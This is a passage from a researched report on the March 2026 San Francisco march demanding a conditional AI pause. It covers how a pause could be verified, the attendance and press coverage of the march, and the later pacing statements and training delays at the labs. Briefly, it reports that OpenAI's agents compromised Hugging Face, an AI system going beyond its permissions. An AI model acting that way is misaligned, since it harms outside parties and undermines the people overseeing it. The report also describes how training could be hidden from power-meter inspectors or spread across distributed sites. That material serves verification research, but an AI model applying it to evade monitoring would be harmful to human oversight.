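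MIRI's draft treaty, which raises the possibility of air strikes, goes much further than the marchers' demand that three executives promise a conditional pause. MIRI's team accepts that governments are not ready for such a treaty and suggests starting with hotlines, joint declarations and shared information about large training runs. Unlike the pledge, the draft includes possible conditions for ending the halt, such as an alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years.

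### What inspectors could check now

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale uses of AI, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Three depend on people and could begin fairly soon, while the other three need equipment that engineers have yet to build or test thoroughly.

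| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Usable with little preparation | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other purposes | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Needs development and testing | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
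| Power meters and other sensors outside the chips | Needs development and testing | Inspectors probably need separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Security features inside the chips | Needs substantial research | Owners may have to replace existing chips |

MIRI's team relies on an estimate that security features strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. The team thinks inspectors could adapt existing chips in one or two years if they already knew where the chips were.

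Power meters have since become more promising. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated measurements. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide. It raised a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

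They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. The disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result in small-scale training. These figures are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data and need confirming at real sites. A meter also helps only where inspectors know there is a data centre.

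Inspectors can already use cruder methods, such as visiting a data centre to check that the chips are off and making sure they stay off. They can also connect chips with slower cables, which hinders training more than running a finished model because current training methods need far more communication between chips. It is harder to prove that a lab serving millions of customers is not also training a model on the same machines.

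Checks on a voluntary pause between labs could start with staff interviews, whistleblower channels and the independent auditors that Stop The AI Race mentioned in its February invitation. None of these requires a new chip. They could catch a large violation at a known company, because many employees would have to keep quiet to hide it, but they would be much less useful for detecting a government's secret project.

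### Hidden training

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden old ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

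| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very good, though deliberate concealment is possible |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Good, unless someone hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Much lower |
| 100 | 117 days | Poor from outside the building |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break MIRI's main limit in less than two weeks. But 1,000 chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small secret project could exceed a very cautious limit long before it could match today's biggest runs. The greater danger is a secret site with tens of thousands of chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide but cannot rule out.

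Purchase records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A dangerous project would need far fewer than that, though one group would have to gather them in secret. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

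Any of the technicians, builders and researchers needed for a secret project might also reveal it. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial crime that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers on a secret AI project might also need asylum for themselves and their families.

Someone evading the pause could also spread one training run across many small sites linked over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, though a skilled operator might disguise the transfers. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research on distributed training as well as the training itself.

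### Algorithms that need less compute

A fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI's team assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would need 81 times less, so sixteen H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found improvements of 2 to 6 times a year, while Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. At the top of that range, the two-year run would shrink to 12 days after one year.

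A limit on training also does not cover what labs can do with a finished model, such as giving it more computing time to work on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a way to gain frontier abilities without spending more on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large training runs "an imprecise approach" and says future agreements may also have to cover post-training and running models.

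The usual reply is to restrict research, but such restrictions are hard to check. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had created about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

The problem may be less severe than this suggests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need big clusters to find out which ones are useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest developers gain much more from new algorithms than small developers do, and concluded that restricting compute could also slow algorithmic progress substantially. There are also probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort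 on algorithmic research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. A short pause could rely on the training limits the organisers propose, but one lasting years would have to be more like MIRI's version, which few of the labs' researchers would readily accept.

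### Chips that accumulate during the pause

Hassabis objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that computing hardware would keep accumulating during a pause, and that labs would use it all when the pause ended. Critics call this build-up an overhang. Compute for the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If the supply of chips kept pace with that growth, a lab that resumed after two years could start a run 25 times larger than its last one. After the six months proposed in 2023, the run could be a little over twice as large.

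Without a pause, the labs would also have reached that scale, but they would have built several models on the way and could have learned from the problems in each. After a pause, they might go straight to the largest. *We're Not Ready* warns more broadly that a temporary ban on large training runs that did not cover algorithms, post-training and new hardware might end in "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense race than before.

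Several things would reduce the jump. Companies that could not train bigger models would have less reason to buy chips, although demand from users would still justify some purchases. MIRI's draft lets its council cap yearly chip production, allowing for replacements and modest growth. An agreement could also lift the limits in steps, requiring labs to build and study a slightly larger model before moving to the next. In an online discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, a supporter of international limits agreed that lifting all restrictions at once after a temporary halt would make very rapid progress more likely.

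Hassabis's objection is therefore good against the pledge as the marchers worded it, because it doesn't limit chip purchases or include a plan for resuming. The objection is weaker against an agreement that controls hardware and ends gradually.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it completely. A slowdown would also avoid a single large jump. But Barnett points out that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow development as to stop it.

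### Countries that do not join

A country outside the agreement could attract researchers and companies that wanted to keep going. In the same discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic thought a pause was highly unlikely to win enough international support. Governments would then either go ahead with too few countries or abandon the pause.

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to make staying out unattractive. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. This is plausible for now because the supply chain still runs through TSMC and ASML, and only three companies make the specialized memory AI chips need. But China, the most important country that might refuse to join, is developing its own supply chain, so export controls would have little effect on it.

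Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could manage a few holdouts as long as they had little hardware. If they had already stockpiled enough chips for a large training run, cutting off new supplies would come too late. MIRI modelled much of its draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside that treaty and North Korea left it. MIRI's team considers even one such failure unacceptable with superintelligence, so its draft allows force against countries that never signed.

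A single holdout can keep the marchers' pledge from taking effect, whereas under MIRI's plan a coalition would stop first and then pressure everyone else.

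## The march of 21 March 2026: route, participants, numbers and press coverage

On the day of the march, the organisers put one question to three chief executives and left aside inspections and compute limits. They planned four hours of walking and speeches in San Francisco. Most of what is known about the march comes from Trazzi, who organised it, and Krueger, who spoke at it. Most news reports were short, and they differ on how many people came and what the marchers wanted.

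### The route

Stop The AI Race published an hour-by-hour plan on its final event page.

| Time | Plan |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Rally outside Anthropic, 500 Howard Street |
| 1:00 | Speeches at Anthropic |
| 1:30 | Walk to OpenAI, 1455 3rd Street |
| 2:15 | Speeches at OpenAI |
| 2:45 | Walk to xAI, 3180 18th Street |
| 3:30 | Short speeches at xAI |
| 3:45 | Walk to Dolores Park |
| 4:00 | Celebration in the park |

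In the February version of the page, Stop The AI Race planned to reach the park an hour earlier and set aside no separate time for speeches. The final plan allowed an hour and three quarters for walking and an hour and a quarter for speeches.

The march seems to have followed the planned route. Campbell reported that the protesters started outside Anthropic and moved on to OpenAI and xAI, and Krueger wrote that he ended the afternoon with other marchers in Dolores Park. Neither gives times, so the marchers may have run late or left people behind.

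The march took place on a Saturday, which suited people with jobs but meant that few of the companies' employees were likely to see it. On a Tuesday earlier that month, about three dozen people had protested outside OpenAI's headquarters against its new military contract. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that people who looked like OpenAI staff walked in and out, carefully avoiding eye contact. Trazzi had argued during the hunger strikes that a protest at a lab's entrance could start arguments among its staff. The organisers gave up some of that chance by marching on a weekend, probably in exchange for a bigger crowd.

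### The speakers

Trazzi later named three of the speakers: Krueger, Soares and Will Fithian, a professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. About two weeks after the march, Krueger described the speeches in an essay, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*.

Krueger thought Fithian's speech was the best of the day. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party, and he grew visibly emotional as he talked about the possibility that his children would have no future. He imagined telling his son, years later, about the grown-ups who had protested so that the boy could grow up.

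Krueger thinks speeches like this matter because many people who worry about AI shut out their feelings. They treat human extinction as an intellectual exercise or joke about it, and then struggle to reach people who have never considered the danger. Most of Fithian's listeners already believed in the danger, and he gave them a way to talk about it to people outside the field. A father's fear is not evidence of how likely extinction is, so a sceptic would have learned little from him on that point.

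Krueger spoke about refusing to accept the unacceptable and about "the lie of AI inevitability". He had written out the speech in advance, which he could remember doing only twice before, once for his appearances at the Canadian parliament earlier that year. A homeless man's shouting threw him off at the start, but he thought the speech went fairly well.

Krueger was attacking an excuse for refusing the pledge. An executive who believes that somebody will build superhuman AI whatever happens can justify trying to build it first, and has little reason to promise to stop. But even if people could stop AI development, they might fail to agree to do it, and most of the labs' case for continuing rests on that difficulty.

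He had been blunter about the danger at the protest outside OpenAI earlier in the month. Platformer reported that he said AI "will kill everybody", or else take away everybody's power and leave them to die slowly.

Neither Krueger nor Trazzi recorded what Soares said. Soares had already made his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. By speaking at the march, he supported a much more modest demand than the international halt his institute wants.

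### Who marched, and why they came

The marchers included researchers, former technology workers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, according to Futurism, which took the list from the Indian news site Firstpost. Reichstadter also attended. The organisers had promised a "peaceful, nonviolent march", so he and PauseAI's members could both join despite their old dispute over tactics.

Trazzi posted pictures of his favourite signs, and exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reproduced the post. Two of the signs read "Your safety plan will fail" and "you wouldn't download the torment nexus". Another used a pun on "paws" to say that the race could be stopped, and a fourth had a message praising blunt communication about "x-risk".

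Some of these signs would have puzzled a passer-by. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction, and people in AI safety have long argued about how bluntly to discuss it in public. The "torment nexus" comes from an internet joke about a technology company that proudly builds the thing a science-fiction writer warned against. Trazzi chose the signs he liked best, so they may not have been typical, but at least some marchers wrote for people who already knew the field.

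This fits Krueger's impression that most of the marchers were people who think AI is quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. He was impressed that the organisers had got them to come, because they had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, such as those run by PauseAI. He wasn't sure why they came this time, but guessed that timing and branding had both helped.

Timing is a plausible explanation. In the month before the march, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI had replaced it as the American military's main supplier of AI after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. The demand may also have helped, since a conditional pause could draw people who would not march for a permanent ban.

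Krueger was more confident about how people had heard of the march. Organisers and volunteers had handed out flyers and promoted it, but he thought virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. He compared it to getting people to see your band at a local bar, where the first audience is the friends, and friends of friends, you can drag along.

Earlier protests in San Francisco had drawn on similar circles. In October 2023, PauseAI and its partners held protests in several countries, announced the day before in *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023). Someone who attended the San Francisco protest commented on the post that about 80 per cent of the participants were personal acquaintances from the Bay Area's rationality, effective altruism and AI alignment communities, and did not think PauseAI had yet sparked an independent protest movement. The March 2026 crowd was several times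 larger, but if Krueger is right, the organisers had mainly drawn more people from the same network.

Krueger hoped for a far larger turnout. In Dolores Park he saw "hundreds and hundreds" of people, many more than had marched, and wondered how many the campaign could recruit next time. He thought the organisers' failure to find a way to get people involved was a bigger problem than people disliking their message.

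His evidence for this is thin. Few people were on the streets that Saturday, and although those he saw honked and cheered, honking takes much less commitment than spending an afternoon marching. He also acknowledged in a footnote that the campaign's message might not be the one that resonates most with most people. Earlier in the month he had told Platformer that he was interested in forming a "broad anti-AI coalition", but by his own description the march did not bring one together.

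### How many people took part

Trazzi told the news site Decrypt that roughly 200 people took part, and most later accounts give that number or one close to it. There are several other figures, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly or nearly 200 | Trazzi | The organiser's estimate of everyone who marched |
| 189 | Stop The AI Race's event page | People who signed up on one website |
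| About 150 | Krueger | A speaker's recollection of the march two weeks later |
| "Dozens" | Campbell | The crowd outside Anthropic |
| About 50 | Krueger | Marchers who went on to Dolores Park |

The "189 Went" on the event page is almost certainly a count of sign-ups, not a head count. The February copy of the page shows "38 Going" in the same place, so the website appears to have changed the wording after the date passed. Some of the 189 probably stayed at home, and other people may have marched without being counted, because Stop The AI Race also let people register anonymously on another site and anyone could turn up without registering. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. The figure is also weak support for Trazzi's estimate, since he could see the list of sign-ups and may have relied on it.

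Krueger mentioned in passing that he was celebrating in the park with about fifty other marchers and that "another hundred or so" had taken part in the march, which makes about 150 in total. He was writing from memory, but he was proud of the event and had no reason to understate its size.

Campbell's "dozens" is harder to interpret. She used the word for the people who gathered outside Anthropic, where the organisers had left an hour for people to arrive before the speeches. A reporter who came early would have seen fewer people than one who stayed to the end of the rally. "Dozens" is also vague enough to cover a crowd of 150, although few readers would imagine so many.

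None of these figures came with a counting method. The best estimate is 150 to 200 people, so the widely repeated "about 200" is at the top of the range.

### Whether it was the largest

The day after the march, Trazzi wrote on X that he had organised "the biggest AI Safety protest in US History". Krueger made the same claim in the title of his essay but said in a footnote that he meant only AI safety protests. He thought people opposed to data centres, or to AI for other reasons, had probably held larger protests.

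He was right to be careful, because Platformer reported that 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capitol in February 2026 against the data centres that companies were building in the state. That is as many as Trazzi claimed for his march and more than Krueger's figures imply. If a protest against data centres counts as a protest about AI, the San Francisco march was at best tied for the largest AI protest in the United States.

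The claim appears sound for American protests about AI safety. Elmore had called the October 2023 protests the largest ever, but she said so before they took place and was counting seven locations in six countries together. Only two of them, San Francisco and Boston, were in the United States. The San Francisco attendee put the crowd there at 30 to 40. Boston would have needed more than 100 people for the American total to reach even the lower estimate for March 2026, which seems unlikely given the San Francisco figure. The worldwide total for 2023 might have come closer. It would have been about 200 if the other six locations had averaged 27 people each.

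The San Francisco march was smaller than one held in London three weeks earlier, and neither Trazzi nor Krueger said it was the largest in the world. On 28 February, more than 300 people marched through King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever focused specifically on AI. The London marchers' main demand was similar to the one in San Francisco. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Hassabis had already done in principle.

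Estimates of the London crowd varied even more widely than those for San Francisco.

- A columnist for The Spectator, Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the warm-up rally at 100 people.
- Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 at the march's peak. It adds that Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards.
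- A volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026).

The volunteer's figure is probably wrong, because it is far above what the organisers claimed. The other figures are compatible, because people joined after the warm-up rally and some may have come only for the meeting. A comparison with San Francisco should use the number who marched. About 300 people marched in London and 150 to 200 in San Francisco, so London's march was between one and a half times and twice as large.

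London's lead would shrink and might disappear if Krueger's narrower test were applied to both marches, counting only people who had come mainly because of extinction, but nobody surveyed either crowd. Transformer's reporter met people in London with many different worries, though PauseAI called the whole event an AI safety protest. Three makers of children's picture books feared that AI companies were copying their work to replace them. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow AI only for legitimate uses, and many people mentioned data centres and the water they consume. Some feared extinction, including a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence who worried about an AI turning him into a paperclip. This refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people.

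An attendance record means little in a movement this small, because almost any large protest can set one while crowds are growing from such a low starting point. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said in London that each of its protests was bigger than the last, but a protest in the summer of 2025 had attracted only a few dozen people. Growth was also uneven. *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported that the campaign's next big march in the city, in July, drew "hundreds", while *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported only about two dozen people at a rally in September.

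### How the press reported it

The local news site SFist (2026) previewed the march the day before, using the event page. It wrote that the organisers had not made clear what they wanted to achieve during a pause, which was a fair criticism of the page. It also wrote that the condition "seems impossible" because every Chinese company would have to agree. SFist compared the march to the early 2010s protests against the private buses that took technology workers to their offices. Those buses had become a symbol of rising housing costs in San Francisco.

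Campbell's report for the television station KGO, known locally as ABC7, was the most important from the day. She interviewed Trazzi and accurately described the demand as a conditional pause. Trazzi told her that once everyone had agreed to it, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". In the part she quoted, he did not explain how.

About half of Campbell's report covered national politics. The White House had just released a legislative framework for AI, and President Trump had encouraged Congress to protect children better while limiting AI companies' liability. Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, compared the proposed limit on liability to Section 230, the law that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He thought the country was still dealing with the consequences of leaving social media companies unaccountable. Scott Wiener,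 the California state senator who wrote SB-1047, accused Trump of having no interest in getting ahead of AI's risks.

The timing gave Campbell a good reason to link the two stories. But she described the framework as dealing with who should make the rules for AI and who should pay when it causes harm, while the marchers wanted companies to stop building more powerful models. She didn't quote Banafa or Wiener on a pause. Viewers would have learned that the protesters and a state senator were both unhappy about AI, but not whether any politician supported the protesters' demand.

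Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), published from New Delhi two days after the march, follows Campbell's report closely, including the "dozens" of protesters and the White House framework. Its text describes a conditional pause, but its headline has the protesters calling for a "Halt to Advanced AI Systems". Mudgal's *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US* (2026), a summary of the Republic World article for the news-condensing app Inshorts, changed "dozens" to "hundreds" and left out the condition. The new number was closer to the truth, but the article she was summarising did not support it.

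Futurism's account of the demand was the most misleading. It opened by saying that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development", and then wrote that they wanted Amodei to commit to pausing, without mentioning the condition that the other labs pause too. The mistake may have come from presenting the march as a sequel to Reichstadter's hunger strike. Futurism quoted what he had said on the ninth day of that strike, when he was asking Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Readers could easily have thought the marchers were demanding the same thing.

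Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reverses the condition. It describes the marchers as wanting companies to halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". Taken literally, each lab would have to stop until all of them agreed to stop, and could then carry on. It also says that companies should promise to pause if the risks became too great. The organisers had not asked on their event page for this kind of capability-triggered pause, which is like the one Anthropic had just abandoned.

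Some outlets got the demand right. exchange4media, which mainly covers advertising and marketing, put it under the heading "A conditional pause, not a complete halt" and explained that the organisers wanted a coordinated slowdown instead of leaving each company to act alone. The Human Rights Research Center, an American nonprofit, also included the condition. But its article, *Residents in San Francisco Protest Against the Frontier AI Race* (Asubonteng, 2026), mistakenly said that Anthropic had released its original Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and replaced it the same month, when the original was already more than two years old. The article also raised the carbon emissions of data centres, which are not part of the organisers' demand.

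Asubonteng's list of sources shows how little original reporting there was. It includes Campbell's report, entered twice under different headlines, the SFist preview, and the articles by Firstpost and Republic World. The photograph at the top is credited to Trazzi, so he was the source of the main quotations, the most common crowd estimate and some of the pictures. This doesn't make the coverage false, but several articles that agree may all rely on him or Campbell.

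The organisers were partly responsible for the confusion about the demand. They had changed its wording several times, and even Krueger described it differently, saying the marchers wanted chief executives to say that they would gladly stop "if governments can solve the coordination problem". The formal demand does not mention governments and asks the executives to commit themselves. Still, every version on the event pages includes the condition that other labs stop too, which was the part most likely to be left out of shortened accounts.

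Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did not respond when asked for comment on the march, and the reports by Campbell, Futurism, exchange4media and Republic World contain no statement from them. OpenAI had also not responded to Platformer's request for comment on the smaller protest outside its headquarters that month.

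## What the companies have said and done since

None of the three companies commented on the march, but by mid-September 2026 the leaders of all four labs had publicly said that AI should advance more slowly. None of their statements amounts to the pledge the marchers demanded. Anthropic came closest in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. In November it unilaterally delayed a training run, which the marchers had not asked any company to do. Most of the other statements support "pacing" AI development, and Amodei has said that pacing does not mean halting.

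### Anthropic's forecast of its own behaviour

On 4 June, Anthropic published a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Claude now produced more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Clark and Favaro thought this trend was leading towards full recursive self-improvement. In an extract reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026), they warned that it might make people more likely to lose control of AI. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" while alignment research and society caught up.

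Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the sentence in which they then said what Anthropic itself would do. Almost every clause in that sentence adds a qualification.

- "If such systems existed": Clark and Favaro meant systems with which developers could confirm that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. No complete system of this kind exists, and the sentence sets no standard for deciding when one is good enough.
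- "we expect that we would": this is a prediction, so Anthropic would break no promise if it turned out to be wrong.
- "slow down or temporarily pause": a slowdown alone would be enough.
- "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so": Anthropic would act along with its closest rivals, so a lab far behind them could not hold up a pause.
- "in a verifiable manner": a rival's word would not be enough.

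Some of this is better drafted than the marchers' demand. The campaign never defined a "major" lab, whereas Clark and Favaro identified the relevant labs by how close they are to the frontier, which is the most sensible test. They also made verification part of the condition, as the organisers had in February before cutting it. But like the marchers, they didn't say who would stop first, since Anthropic would act only if others "also did so".

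Stop the AI Race replied that "expects" is not a commitment. The organisers are right. A rival deciding whether to halt a training run worth billions needs to know what Anthropic will do, and Anthropic can change its mind after giving only a forecast. Anthropic had withdrawn a firmer promise in February and could not foresee the terms of a future agreement, which could justify cautious wording. But the sentence already protected the company against careless or dishonest rivals, and Anthropic could have replaced "expect" with "commit" without losing any of those protections.

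The marchers had also wanted the promise to come from the chief executive. Clark and Favaro wrote as "we" on behalf of Anthropic, but Amodei was not an author of the post.

The post also concluded that an agreement among American companies would not be enough, because a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that quotes this conclusion, calls reaching such an agreement "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race cannot slow down.

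Like reports of the march, some coverage of Anthropic's post left out the condition, which made the company look readier to stop than it was. Fortune wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", and the Genetic Literacy Project wrote in a headline that it was calling for a slowdown. Quartz (2026) more accurately described a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together. The Future of Life Institute was also careful, writing that Anthropic had urged companies to "consider" slowing or pausing.

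### The employees' letter of July

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said industry, government and society might need a way to gain time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development.

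The signatories did not ask for a pause, say when one would be justified, or promise to take part in one. The letter was much easier to sign than the employees' pledge proposed online in May, because the signatories gave up nothing and left the next step to the federal government.

But many of them were senior. Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. The letter's website displays 20 names first. Amodei is the only chief executive of the four labs among them, and none of the 20 works for xAI. The signatories' comments on the site are personal and do not necessarily represent their employers' views.

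Some of those comments go further than the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought that the plan would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

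Schulman also gave a good reason for signing a letter that made no promises. He thought it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A public list of senior signatories from competing companies should make the labs trust one another a little more if they are in an assurance game, though it changes nothing if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

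Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI temporarily paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Four leaders endorse pacing

On the morning of Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. By that evening, the leaders of the three other labs had supported him on X. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes both events.

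Musk responded first, about an hour after the essay appeared, with "Dario is right". His reply surprised people because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. His AI company had by then changed its name from xAI to SpaceXAI. Altman wrote at half past twelve, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis replied at seven in the evening and was the most guarded of the three. He agreed with the essay's direction but thought "the details need working through".

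These public statements came from the people the marchers wanted to hear from, and Altman and Musk had now joined the call for a slower pace. But none of the three said what his own company would do, by when, or on what condition. Hassabis may have had less power to commit his company than he did at Davos, since Berkowitz described him as Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Musk had signed the 2023 letter and still founded xAI.

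They were also endorsing pacing rather than a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to align and protect each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
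2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected to need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. This commitment, on verification, was the closest any lab had come to a firm promise since March. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called the evaluators the key to checking any promise about pace. Anthropic had agreed to something very like the independent auditors in the organisers' February demand, but not to the pause those auditors were supposed to check. By November it had begun working with the evaluators.

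Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, too, acknowledged that a shift towards safety would have a cost, but said it was worth it to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do. That decision has a cost, but it doesn't require OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

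### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after the endorsements, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among the executives at the meeting.

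The accord is signed, so it carries more weight than a post on X. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is nearly the opposite of a pause. Amodei later pointed out that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Its audits might therefore help verify a slowdown if the companies ever agreed to one.

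The industry has discussed ways to pace AI development, and Altman described three of them to OpenAI's staff at a meeting. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which reports the meeting, predicts that OpenAI will struggle to pace its own technology and that getting every other frontier developer to agree on a method will be even harder.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was postponing the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

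Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company had also paused some model launches. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Customers could keep using the existing models.

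The delay differs from the pledge in almost every respect. Anthropic did not wait for any rival to stop, and it alone decides when the delay ends. The delay affects one training run, while research on better models continues, and it creates no obligation for the next model. The pledge would require nothing of Anthropic until every other major lab had stopped, and would then halt all of Anthropic's frontier development.

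The reason for the delay is much closer to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. The company judged that its protections were not good enough for the next model and waited, although it no longer had to. This weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of its lead without a promise from anyone else.

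A lab can accept a short delay on its own because it can expect to stay near the frontier. Most of the labs' arguments against a unilateral pause concern a much longer halt, after which they could no longer study the most advanced systems. But a short delay does little to change what rivals gain by racing. OpenAI could use the six weeks to catch up, and Anthropic's announcement gives it no reason not to.

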